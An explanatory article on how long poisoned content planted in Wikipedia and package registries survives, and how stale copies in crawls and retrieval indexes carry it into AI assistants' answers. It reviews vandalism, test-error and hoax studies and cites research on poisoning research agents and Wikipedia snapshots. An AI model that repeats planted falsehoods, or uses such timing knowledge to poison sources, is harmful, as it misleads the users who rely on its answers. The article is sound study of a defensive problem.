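# How long poisoned content survives in the sources that AI assistants retrieve from

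## The path from an edited page to an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews answer many questions by looking up text and writing an answer from it. Some of that text is user-generated content, which the public posts on platforms such as Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to three open-source research agents, programs that run many web searches and report the results. User-generated content platforms supplied 17 to 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved. The questions leaned towards topics on which people consult forums, such as cancelling a subscription, so the share across all questions may well be lower. Assistants that write software similarly depend on package registries such as npm and PyPI, public services that let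 programmers install shared code and almost anyone upload it.

Open access lets people deliberately put false or malicious material into these sources. Such material is planted content, and it is poisoned if the person who planted it meant to change what an AI system says or does. On Wikipedia, planted content includes vandalism (bad-faith edits that damage a page, whether obviously or subtly) and hoaxes (invented content written to pass as true). Editors usually undo both with a revert, an edit that restores an earlier version of the page. The harm that planted content does through an assistant depends partly on how long it stays up and partly on what happens to the copies that other people's computers make in the meantime.

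### One false sentence

In an invented example, someone edits Wikipedia's article on the Harl Bridge at 09:00 on a Monday to add the false sentence "The bridge closed to lorries in March." Another editor notices it at 09:40 and reverts it. The sentence's survival time, from its appearance in the source to its removal, is 40 minutes. Nearly all of that is detection lag, the time before any person or tool recognises the content as bad. Whoever spots a bad edit on Wikipedia can usually undo it at once, but the finder of a bad package has to report it to the registry and wait for an administrator to act, so the time after detection can matter too.

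At 09:20 a machine copies the article. The copy may be part of a crawl, in which software automatically visits and copies web pages for a search engine or an AI company. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a crawl that copied 2.10 billion pages between 2 and 18 June, each as it stood when the software visited. The copy may instead come from a snapshot, which captures a whole source as it stood at a set time. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of itself, called database dumps, that anyone can download.

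Whoever holds the copy then prepares it for searching. Xiong and Zhang (2026), for example, describe in *SimpleWikiSearch* how they converted the English Wikipedia dump of 1 June 2026 to plain text and split 7,189,602 articles into 10,837,506 passages with a target length of 1,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Articles are split because retrieval software generally matches short, coherent stretches of text more reliably than long documents, as *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) explains for a system in industrial use.

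The resulting searchable store is called a retrieval index. Xiong and Zhang's index lets a program find a passage by its words or by its embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. The index stores each passage with the article's title and number and the passage's position. Its listed fields don't include who wrote a sentence or when. The bridge sentence, which was 20 minutes old and unchecked, would look the same in an index like this as a sentence that had stood for ten years.

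On Wednesday a driver asks an assistant whether a lorry can cross the Harl Bridge. The retrieval software turns the question into an embedding, finds the passages nearest to it, and gives their text to the language model along with the question. The model writes that the bridge closed to lorries in March, and cites Wikipedia. The article was corrected two days earlier. A driver who follows the link will see the correction, but a model that follows it may see an older copy. In Xiong and Zhang's environment, links with Wikipedia's own address open a stored copy, which they froze so that other researchers could repeat their experiments.

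### Four separate times

Four periods run along this chain:

- **Survival time at the source:** 09:00 to 09:40.
- **Delay before copying:** 20 minutes. Had it been 50 minutes, the copy would have missed the sentence.
- **Life of the copy:** from 09:20 until its holder replaces or deletes it.
- **Life of anything derived from the copy:** the answer in the driver's chat history, say, or a forum post in which the driver repeats it. The forum post is a new source with a survival time of its own, and later crawls can pick it up.

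Removing a sentence at the source ends its survival time, but assistants can still retrieve it from a copy made earlier. Let *c* be the time from posting until the page is copied, *s* the time until the sentence is removed at the source, and *r* the time until the holder replaces the copy. If *c* is smaller than *s*, the copy contains the sentence, and assistants can retrieve it from shortly after *c* until *r*. From *s* onwards the copy is stale, meaning that it still holds content already removed from the source, and it stays stale for *r − s*. If the holder rebuilds the index once a month and *r* is 30 days, a sentence that lasted 40 minutes on Wikipedia remains retrievable for almost the whole month.

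A quicker revert makes *s* smaller, so the page is more likely to be copied after the revert. The revert doesn't change a copy that has already been made, because the index is stored separately on someone else's machines.

Holders return to their sources at very different rates. Google may recrawl a news homepage every few minutes but wait a month before revisiting a page that has not changed for years, and it sometimes reuses crawled data instead of requesting the page again. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to companies, offers snapshots, single articles on request and a real-time stream of updates. Copying more often replaces stale text sooner but also picks up more short-lived edits. A company using the stream could learn of the 09:40 revert almost at once, but it would also have received the false sentence at 09:00, which a company using a monthly snapshot would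 most likely have missed.

### Retrieval, live search and training

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched for that question. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A RAG system has a store of text, a retriever that picks passages from it, and a language model, called the generator, that writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues distinguished what the generator had learned in training, which is held in its parameters (the numbers that make up the model), from the text available to it in the store.

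Researchers tested how much a system's answers depend on the index it searches. They built one index from a December 2016 Wikipedia dump and another from a December 2018 dump, listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With the 2016 index, the system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68 percent of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12 percent in one direction and 4 percent in the other. The model was the same throughout, so its answers depended on which copy of Wikipedia it searched. The exact figures are dated, because today's models retain far more from training and may sometimes contradict a retrieved passage. But a model is unlikely to have learned anything that would contradict a passage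 about something as obscure as a bridge closure.

Zhang and colleagues apply the term "RAG" mainly to systems with a fixed store and contrast it with agents that search the live web. Google applies it to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which draw on the ordinary Search index. The wider usage is more useful here because the model answers from fetched text in both cases. In Google's system, the model turns one question into several related searches. A page has to be in the index before an AI answer can show it, so delays in Google's crawling also affect those answers.

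Other assistants can go to the page itself. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a tool that lets the model decide whether to search, and then open a page or look for text within it. The tool has live access by default, but a developer can restrict it to cached and indexed results. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can retrieve the full text of a given page, but the text may come from a cache and not be the latest version. AWS's *Web Search* serves both searches and page requests from a stored snapshot of the web unless the developer chooses otherwise.

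Even a "live" search can return old copies. The search engine finds pages through its index, and the snippet it shows for each result may predate a revert. Agents sometimes read only the snippet. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that Zhang and colleagues' three agents send, so by default those agents saw only about 25 words of a Reddit thread. Fetching the live page avoids old copies but can pick up a false edit sooner. A live fetch on Wednesday would return the corrected Harl Bridge article, but at 09:10 on Monday it would have returned the false sentence before any crawler had copied it.

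Training a model on the same text instead adjusts the model's parameters over an enormous body of writing, leaving no stored passage to replace or delete. Lewis and colleagues updated their system by swapping the index, whereas a model that relies on its parameters alone needs more training to be updated. The companies also use separate bots to collect text for training and retrieval. OpenAI runs GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for visits triggered by a user's request. Anthropic has the same division between ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. However, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both bots.

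### Ten edits and their survival curve

One edit has one survival time. For many edits, researchers use a survival curve, which gives the share of bad edits still present after time *t*:

S(t) = (bad edits that last longer than t) ÷ (all bad edits)

In an invented example, ten edits last 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 20 and 40 minutes, 10 hours, and 3 days.

| Time since posting | Edits still present | S(t) |
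|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 40% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 20% |
| 1 day | 1 | 10% |
| 3 days | 0 | 0% |

The median survival time is the point at which the curve reaches one half, here 5 minutes. The mean is the area under the curve. The ten times add up to 5,000 minutes, so the mean is 500 minutes, which is more than eight hours and a hundred times the median. The three-day edit accounts for 4,320 of the 5,000 minutes. If nobody had noticed it for 90 days, the mean would have been about nine days, and the median would still have been 5 minutes.

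For copying, the mean time that bad edits stand matters more than the median, which describes a typical edit. The chance that a snapshot taken at a random moment includes an edit is proportional to how long the edit stands, so total standing time determines how much planted content snapshots pick up. If these ten edits appeared at random moments, the three-day edit would make up 86 percent of the bad edits that snapshots caught, and the five quickest together well under 1 percent. A source can therefore have a short median and still pass long-lived falsehoods to those who copy it.

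The survival time of an edit that nobody has found is also unknown, except that it is longer than the edit's present age. Statisticians call such cases censored, and a study that leaves them out makes the survival curve fall too fast.

How long content survives is also different from its exposure, which is how often people or programs read or retrieve it. Suppose the three-day edit is in an article with two visits a day, and one of the four-minute edits is in a film star's biography with 50 visits a minute. The three-day edit gets 6 views and the four-minute edit gets 200. Likewise, a stale passage can stay in an index for a year without ever matching a question.

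A poisoned page may not affect the answer even if the agent retrieves it. Zhang and colleagues separately count whether the agent retrieves the poisoned page, whether the report cites it, and whether the report mentions the product or other item that the attacker wants to promote. They saw no mentions in runs where the agent had not retrieved the page, so in their results the chance of a mention is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance of a mention given retrieval.

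### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of record covers the whole chain.

| Evidence | What it can measure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit logs | Survival times of edits that somebody reverted | Bad edits that nobody has found |
| Planted test errors | Detection lag from an exactly known start, including errors that nobody catches | Long survival, because experimenters clean up after themselves |
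| Records of exposed hoaxes | How long the worst cases lasted | How common such cases are |
| Removal records of package registries | Time from upload to removal, and sometimes downloads | Malicious packages that nobody has reported |
| Spam studies | How long unwanted posts and pages stay up | Falsehoods that do not look like spam |
| Measurements of snapshots and crawls | Delay before copying and life of the copy | Whether any question retrieves the copy |
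| Laboratory tests | What a model does with planted text once it has it | Survival time, which the experimenter sets |
| Observations of deployed assistants | Whether planted content reaches real answers | The age and contents of the index behind them |

When laboratory tests report high success rates, it is easy to overlook that they leave out moderation. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, software adds the planted text every time a search returns the target page. No moderator ever deletes it, so the results describe an attack in which the text survives indefinitely.

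## How quickly vandalism on Wikipedia is reverted

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, along with the time of each edit and usually a short comment by the editor, so researchers can measure how long vandalism lasted years afterwards without editing the site. They search the edit history for reverts, work out which edit each revert undid, and calculate the time between the two. Measured this way, about half of the vandalism that editors find and undo lasts roughly five minutes or less. Estimates of how long the rest lasts differ far more, partly because the studies count different things as vandalism.

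### Early measurements, 2003 to 2009

The earliest large count comes from Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004). They used Wikipedia's database from May 2003, which held 130,596 content pages. A program can't recognise vandalism in general, so they looked for one crude form, the mass deletion. They counted a version of a page as a mass deletion if it was at least 90 percent smaller than the page's previous maximum size, excluding redirects and versions by administrators. The 3,574 mass deletions survived for a median of 2.8 minutes and a mean of 7.7 days.

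Some of those deletions looked well meant, so Viégas and colleagues also picked out 47 in which the remaining text contained a particular obscenity, all of which they considered unmistakably malicious. The median time to revert them was 1.7 minutes, but the mean was 1.8 days, so at least one of these pages must have stayed vandalized for several days.

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, analyzed a much larger set, 58 million edits made up to October 2006. They used checksums, short codes computed from a text, to find identical versions of a page. When a later version matched an earlier one, they treated all versions in between as reverted. They counted reverted versions as damaged if the revert's comment mentioned vandalism or contained the label of an anti-vandalism tool or bot. They found 2.1 million incidents and classified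 about 5 percent of all versions as damaged.

One study used page views instead of minutes to measure how long damage to Wikipedia articles lasted. Editors repaired 42 percent of incidents within one estimated view, but 11 percent lasted more than 100 views, 0.75 percent more than 1,000, and 0.06 percent (1,260 incidents) more than 10,000.

Both teams could time only the damage that somebody had undone. Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, avoided part of this problem by reading the article histories himself. He drew 100 random articles from the English Wikipedia and searched back through each history for the most recent clear case of vandalism. He found none in 75 of them. In the other 25, editors had repaired 23 cases, with a median time of four minutes. Two were still in place when Cobb found them, including a subtle change made more than two years earlier, in February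 2007. Including both unrepaired cases raises the median only to five minutes.

The longest of Cobb's 23 repaired cases lasted 152,996 minutes, or 106 days. The mean of the 23 is about five days, and that one case accounts for 89 percent of the total. Cobb concluded that the mean was useless here. He fitted the times with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of edits still present falls as a power of the time elapsed:

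S(t) ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.25 and 0.40

If α, the exponent of the power-law survival curve, is 0.3, half of the edits that survive ten days will also survive a hundred. When α is below 1, the area under the curve keeps growing as the observation period gets longer, so the mean survival time never converges. Twenty-five cases are too few to estimate α precisely, but the other studies also found a long tail.

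For copies of Wikipedia, though, the total time that vandalism stays up matters more than the median. Under a curve like Cobb's, a small number of very old edits account for most of that total.

### How often readers meet damage

Priedhorsky and colleagues also estimated exposure, which required knowing how often people had viewed each article while it was damaged. Old view logs no longer existed. The team did have a sample of one in ten requests to Wikipedia's servers from April and May 2007, and it scaled those figures back in time:

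r(X, t) = r(X, now) × R(t)/R(now) × Z(now)/Z(t)

Here r is the view rate of article X, R is the view rate of Wikipedia as a whole, and Z is the number of articles. An article with 1,000 views a day in April 2007 is estimated to have had 298 a day in June 2004, when Wikipedia had about a twentieth of the traffic but about a sixth as many articles. The method assumes that articles keep roughly the same popularity relative to one another, which is doubtful for anything in the news.

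Of an estimated 51 billion Wikipedia page views between September 2002 and October 2006, 188 million were of damaged pages, or about one in 270. In October 2006, the last month of the study, the rate was one in 150. The duration of individual incidents had been fairly stable since 2004, so the researchers attributed the rise to more frequent damage. Part of the measured rise occurred because editors had become more likely to label their repairs. Correcting for this reduced the growth in exposure between 2003 and 2006 from 18-fold to 14-fold.

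To check the rule for spotting damage, three judges read 676 reverted versions without seeing the revert comments. Most of the judges considered 77 percent of the versions flagged by the rule to be damaged, and the rule flagged 62 percent of the versions that most of them considered damaged. Dividing 0.77 by 0.62 suggests that about a quarter more reverted versions were damaged than the rule counted. If readers saw the missed damage as often as the rest, the overall chance of seeing damage would be nearer 0.0046.

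Two articles show that the number of times damaged text is viewed depends only loosely on how long it lasts. In early 2006 someone deleted the whole text of "Message", which was the top Google result for that word. The page stayed blank for 35 hours and was viewed about 120,000 times in that period. The article was edited only about once every 19 days, and possibly none of the readers who saw the blank page were editors. The article "Wiki" received many bad edits in October 2006. Editors repaired most of them within minutes or hours, but more than a tenth of the article's 3.1 million views that month were still of a damaged page.

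*What Wikipedia Deletes* (West and Lee, 2011) estimated exposure to a narrower class of material, text so harmful or legally risky that administrators later removed it from the public edit history as well. Readers of the English Wikipedia viewed such text about 5.9 million times in 2010, or 0.007 percent of all page views. Ordinary vandalism doesn't qualify for this kind of removal, so the much lower figure doesn't mean that exposure to damage had fallen since 2006.

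The 0.0037 estimate is about twenty years old. In an email that WSC (2021) quoted on a mailing list, Aaron Halfaker wrote that he had wanted to repeat the analysis and extend it past 2007 but had never done so. The estimate also reflects what human readers see, so popular articles count for more. A program that copies each article once counts them all equally, so the share of damaged pages it copies could be higher or lower.

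### Revert times since 2021

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give the most useful recent distribution of revert times in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They were studying whether an attacker could time a malicious edit to land in a Wikipedia snapshot, so they needed to know how long such an edit would stand. Because they thought it unethical to test this with bad edits, they took all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by phrases that editors and their tools often put in comments. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it.

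Editors made about half of these reverts within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, and roughly 32 percent took more than an hour. Cobb's list of times allows a comparison at the same points:

| Time since the edit | Still present: Cobb, 23 repaired cases | Still present: Cobb, all 25 cases | Still present: Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 43% | 48% | about 50% |
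| 1 hour | 30% | 36% | about 32% |
| 1 day | 13% | 20% | about 10% |

With so few cases, Cobb's percentages could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. The samples also differ, since Cobb weighted every article equally, whereas articles with many reverts dominate a count of all edits. Even so, the two curves are close for studies twelve years apart, and they don't show the slowest third of reverts becoming much faster.

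Carlini and colleagues also put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 10 percent of the edits lasted at least 24 hours, they add at least 2.4 hours to the mean. The 22 percent that lasted between an hour and a day add at least another 0.2, bringing the minimum to 2.6 hours. Rounding could explain the difference, but only if almost nothing lasted much longer than a day, and Cobb's three slowest repairs took 1.7, 10 and 106 days. The true mean is probably well above 2.5 hours.

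In a count from May 2026, the slowest reverts took far longer. xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, queried the edit records of all the wikis run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, and found 467 million reverted versions.

| Time until the revert | Share of reverted versions |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% |
| 2 to 7 days | 6.6% |
| 7 to 30 days | 8.4% |
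| 30 to 90 days | 6.9% |
| 90 days to a year | 9.5% |
| More than a year | 13.4% |

Nearly 45 percent of these versions lasted more than two days, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that only about 10 percent of reverts took more than one day. Most of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. The 2026 query covers every year, every kind of page and every wiki, and it counts any version that a later edit undid, whatever the reason. xcollazo ranked wikis by the share of reverts that came in a later calendar month than the original edit, and all thirty wikis on the list are Wiktionaries, which are dictionaries. On the Lao Wiktionary, that share was 99.5 percent of 247,497 reverted versions. Routine maintenance by bots is a more likely explanation than vandalism.

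Earlier research on bots supports that reading. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) examines how long it took one bot to revert another. The median for articles across all the languages studied was 62 days, and on the English Wikipedia it rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Reverts after such long gaps are usually not conflicts. The 2026 table is therefore a poor guide to how long vandalism lasts, although it does include any vandalism that was repaired slowly.

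The Wikimedia Foundation's staff and volunteers plan technical work on a public tracker called Phabricator, and several of their measurements leave out slow reverts. One plan for evaluating Automoderator, a tool that reverts bad edits automatically, is to measure the median revert time on eleven Wikipedias, including the English, Spanish, Japanese, Persian and Indonesian editions. It counts an edit as vandalism only if a different editor reverted it within 12 hours and the person who made it had fewer than 15 edits and had started editing less than 48 hours earlier. That definition may work well for comparing the weeks before and after a change, but it excludes vandalism that lasted longer, such as an edit that stood for a month, so the median will always be below 12 hours.

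The first analysis in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata* omitted reverts that took more than 48 hours. Wikidata is Wikimedia's database of structured facts. A colleague recommended the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and so gives long ones less weight. In one of the colleague's examples, the numbers 1, 100, 2, 3, 76 and 88 have an ordinary mean of 45 and a geometric mean of about 13. Using the geometric mean makes a chart steadier from month to month, but it plays down the edits that took longest to revert. Another note on Wikimedia Phabricator, from 2025, supports the 48-hour limit for the larger wikis, where editors make most of their reverts within that time.

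German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) reports a related delay, the time until an established user reviews an edit by someone who has not logged in. On 29 June 2024, the median wait was 29 minutes and the mean nearly 27 hours, and 5 percent of edits waited more than three and a half days. These aren't survival times for vandalism, because most of the edits that reviewers check may be good. Pages with an edit still awaiting review on that date had been waiting an average of 12 days and 17 hours. This average may not cover the same kinds of edit as the 27-hour mean, but a gap like this is to be expected, because the queue at any single moment contains mainly the slow cases.

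### Obvious and subtle damage

The median revert time of a few minutes mostly reflects damage that anyone can see. In a study by Priedhorsky and colleagues, three judges sorted 308 incidents by type, and an incident could have more than one type. Nonsense appeared in 53 percent, offensive text in 28 percent, and misinformation, such as a changed date or an inserted "not", in 20 percent. The judges often disagreed about misinformation. All three found it in 28 incidents, two found it in another 34, and only one found it in 64 more. They disagreed even though they knew that each edit had been reverted and often spent a minute or two checking it.

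West and Lee's figures show how much it matters whether offending text is easy to notice. They measured how long the text stayed in the current version of the article, where ordinary readers would see it. The median was about two minutes across all incidents, but 21 days for copyright violations. Most of the other removals concerned things like insults and sexual claims about named people, whereas text copied from a book or website can read well. Editors often revised the article without noticing the copied text. A copyright incident spanned 12.5 versions of the article on average, while 89 percent of all incidents spanned just one.

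*Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to US politicians' Wikipedia pages during the 2024 presidential election cycle, using a model to predict the risk that each edit would be reverted. Editors responded swiftly to high-risk edits, but problematic edits with lower scores could stay for extended periods. Both the number of edits and the predicted risk rose sharply around major political events. Overt misinformation made up only about 1 percent of the more than 1,700 edits labelled by hand, and those cases more often involved biased wording than false facts.

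That 1 percent comes from heavily watched pages at a time of intense attention, so it is weak evidence about obscure articles. The contrast between high-risk and low-risk edits is more relevant to poisoned content. Someone who wants an assistant to repeat a false sentence has good reason to make it sound like the rest of the article, as the author of a hoax does. The copyright cases are probably a better guide to how long such a sentence would last than the obscene page blankings. They are an imperfect guide because an editor can expose copied text by finding the original, but has to check an invented date against a reliable source.

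### Which way the measurements err

Some of the methods underestimate how long vandalism survives. When several bad edits come in a row, Carlini and colleagues measure only from the last one, as they acknowledge. Priedhorsky and colleagues found an average of 1.4 damaged versions per incident, so this can't be rare. Searching for phrases in comments also over-represents quick repairs, because tools and bots add standard comments automatically, whereas a reader who corrects an old error may not leave a comment. When Carlini and colleagues extended their method to other languages, it again detected only some of the reverts, often automated ones, and they regarded the resulting mean as a lower bound.

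Matching whole versions of a page avoids the dependence on comments, but it also misses some repairs. Suppose a vandal changes a date, another editor adds a paragraph, and a third corrects the date. No complete version of the page appears twice, so a search for matching checksums finds no revert. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) calls this the distant revert problem. The longer a false date stands, the more likely it is that someone will edit the article in the meantime, so the method tends to miss slow repairs in particular. Priedhorsky and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 94 percent of identifiable reverts restored an exact earlier version, but that percentage excludes repairs made after other changes and without a comment identifying them as reverts.

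A search for matches must also go back far enough. For edits made to the English Wikipedia on 15 March 2026, xcollazo's query found 3,491 reverts when it searched 48 hours of history and 8,931 when it searched all of it. The shorter search missed not only slow repairs but also quick repairs to rarely edited articles. If an article has stood unchanged for a year and an editor removes vandalism from it within a minute, the restored version is a year old, so a two-day search won't find it.

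Other errors usually make survival look longer. Priedhorsky and colleagues had judges read 676 reverted versions, and the majority considered only 403 of them, or 60 percent, to be damaged. The rest included content disputes and editors changing their minds about their own work. A count of every reverted version, like the 2026 one, includes all of these. Misclassified cases can also make up most of the extreme cases. In the 2007 study, nine incidents appeared to have drawn more than 100,000 views, but eight of them turned out not to be damage.

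Faulty records can falsely show that edits were reverted after a long time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* describes a page with two versions that had no checksum, one of them because someone had deleted that version. The software treated the two missing checksums as a match and marked the three months of edits between them as reverted. It also counted page moves and protection changes as reverts because they leave the text unchanged.

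Even a correct match can overstate how long false text was up. In October 2005 someone replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a claim that he was a college student and a frequent liar. Another editor removed the claim the next day but did not restore the introduction, which stayed missing until February 2006. Priedhorsky and colleagues counted this as one three-month incident, which is a fair measure of how long the article was damaged but not of how long the false claim was up.

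Counting reverts of good edits can make vandalism appear to last longer or shorter than it does. Disputes between editors may take months to resolve, which adds some very long times to the data. Bots usually act within seconds, so their mistakes add very short times. Initial data on Wikimedia Phabricator suggest that other editors reverse about 10 percent of the reverts made by anti-vandalism bots. If all the edits restored this way were good, counting them would make vandalism look slightly shorter-lived than it is.

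Undetected damage, the censored cases that edit logs leave out, is a larger problem than any of these. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement*, 68 percent of the versions saved on the Swedish Wikipedia in October 2024 remained unreviewed. Most of those had low predicted risk, but the German and Polish editions had a noticeable percentage of unreviewed edits with elevated risk. An unreviewed edit may be harmless, and someone may have read it without leaving a record. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* reports that even when someone reverts an edit, the records generally don't show how they found the problem, whether through a systematic check or by luck.

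Simple arithmetic shows how undetected edits would change the curve. Let *u* be the share of bad edits that nobody finds during the period of study, and S_log(t) the survival curve for the edits that somebody reverts. The curve for all bad edits is then:

S(t) = u + (1 − u) × S_log(t)

In Cobb's sample, 2 of 25 cases remained unrepaired, so *u* was 8 percent. Applying this rate to Carlini and colleagues' figures raises the share of vandalism still present after five minutes from 50 to 54 percent and the share still present after a day from 10 to 17 percent, but hardly changes the median survival time.

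Total standing time changes far more. Suppose 100 bad edits appear on the same day, eight are never found, and the other 92 last five days on average, as Cobb's repaired cases did. After a year, the eight have stood for a combined 2,920 days and the 92 for 460, so the undetected edits make up 86 percent of the total. The real share could be higher or lower, because Cobb's estimate of *u* rests on two cases and he looked only for clear vandalism. He could easily have missed a plausible falsehood that he would have had to look up.

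## Planted test errors and long-lived hoaxes

People have planted test errors in Wikipedia several times since 2004, and these errors can reveal some of the damage that doesn't appear in edit logs. Small, plausible falsehoods often lasted longer than most of the vandalism in the logs, and records of hoax articles show that some invented material stays for years.

### Inserting errors and waiting

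In August 2004 Alexander Halavais, a professor, opened a Wikipedia account under a pseudonym and put 13 false statements into 13 articles. Two of the subtler ones, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), were that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais expected the obscure errors to last. According to CommerceNet, he planned to wait a couple of weeks and fix whatever remained. Other editors removed all 13 within three hours.

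*On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus 2009) explains that an editor noticed one account making bad changes and undid them all. The 13 removals were therefore not 13 separate discoveries, though people often cite this case as proof that Wikipedia corrects itself quickly. The more falsehoods someone inserts in a short time, the likelier editors are to find any particular one, which Magnus calls the association effect. This effect mostly doesn't apply to someone who plants a single sentence.

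Slower tests had very different results. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative*, the Slashdot user Frozen North described inserting five errors over five days, all of which stayed until Frozen North removed them. The journalist Dan Tynan added a harmless invented fact to a technology executive's biography, and it lasted three months, through nearly 200 edits.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus ran a more systematic test, reported in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In November and December 2007 he inserted short invented claims, which he called fibs, mainly into biographies of philosophers, and tried to make them hard to connect with one another. He removed any that were still there after 48 hours.

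The log Magnus published in *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists 36 fibs. Editors reverted 15, flagged three as doubtful and left 18 alone. Some of the reverts were linked because one editor undid the fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green together, and another, who mostly patrolled for vandalism, did the same for Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas. After adjusting for these links and other factors, Magnus counted 10 of 28 fibs, or 36 percent, as corrected or flagged within 48 hours. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be between 20 and 55 percent.

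Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reported a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, which can only describe the fibs that editors caught. By Magnus's adjusted count, editors had caught fewer than half of the fibs by the end of the test, so the median for all of them was more than 48 hours. The much shorter median in Carlini and colleagues' revert data doesn't contradict this, because it also covers only the edits that editors caught.

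Judging by the log, editors also often removed a fib without establishing that it was false. One editor deleted an invented nickname for Martin Heidegger for giving "undue weight to trivial assertion". The editor who removed a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings, three minutes after it appeared, sent a standard warning about adding unsourced content. None of the fibs in the log has a reference. A planted sentence with a convincing citation would avoid the objection about sourcing and would probably survive longer.

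Chance also affected whether editors caught a fib. After 48 hours, nobody had touched the one about David Hume's wrestling. About four hours later, a vandal turned part of the same article into sexually explicit nonsense, and the editor who cleaned it up noticed the fib and asked for a citation.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although both the site and its community had changed. Better tools against vandalism had apparently done little to catch isolated, plausible errors in their first two days. Neither test shows how long the remaining fibs would have lasted.

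### The ethical objection

Inserting errors to see who notices is vandalism. Readers may believe the false text, and volunteers who never agreed to take part have to clean it up. CommerceNet's post praised how quickly Wikipedia had repaired Halavais's changes but called vandalizing it this way a terrible idea. When Halavais later became a vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which publishes guidance on research ethics, Silicon Valley Watcher published a reader's complaint about the appointment.

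A larger experiment would do more harm and might also be less informative. As Anderson noted, editors would be more likely to connect the errors and react more harshly, so the results would reflect their response to the experiment. Measuring long-term survival would also require leaving false statements in place for months.

Later researchers, including Carlini et al. and Zhang et al., have therefore mostly used existing records or simulations instead of altering the live site. Studies of existing records can also cover much longer periods.

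### Hoax articles

In the largest such study, *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Kumar, West and Leskovec collected 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. The articles described invented people, places or events, or presented real but unimportant people as important. The researchers left out false facts inside genuine articles because Wikipedia has no way of tagging a single fact as a hoax.

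Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles in a process called patrol. Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers reached 80 percent of new articles within an hour and 95 percent within a day. Patrollers flagged 12,901 hoaxes and let 2,692 through, or about one in six. The researchers measured survival from when an article was patrolled to when somebody flagged it.

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes not yet flagged |
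|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 1 day | 8% |
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 4% |
| 1 year | about 1% |

After the first hour, the curve falls very slowly. A hoax that had lasted one day had a 90 percent chance of lasting at least another day, a 50 percent chance of another month and an 18 percent chance of another year. The chance of surviving kept rising with age, as in the power law that Cobb fitted to vandalism. Editors deleted 88 percent of the hoaxes within a day of flagging them, so the delay after flagging added little to how long they survived.

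The quick start of this curve is a poor guide to how long poisoned sentences survive. New-page patrol examines new articles, but someone who wants to mislead an assistant can add a line to an existing one, as Magnus did. About 64 percent of his fibs survived two days, while 8 percent of the hoax articles survived one day. Patrol may also have slowed since the study. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which compares 311 hoaxes with about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects, describes patrol as always having a backlog.

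Most of the hoaxes had few readers. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week, the median was three views a day, close to the 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. One percent got 100 or more views a day. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be found sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the longest-lived hoaxes got the most views in total. Over their lifetimes, 375 hoaxes got more than 1,000 views each, and 24 got more than 10,000.

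Kumar and colleagues then compared the 301 successful hoaxes with hoaxes that patrollers caught, genuine articles, and genuine articles that somebody had wrongly flagged, to see what distinguished the successful ones. They counted a hoax as successful if it passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

| | Genuine | Successful hoax | Hoax caught at patrol | Genuine but wrongly flagged |
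|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 | 81 |
| Median links to other articles | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean share of plain text in the page's source | 58% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
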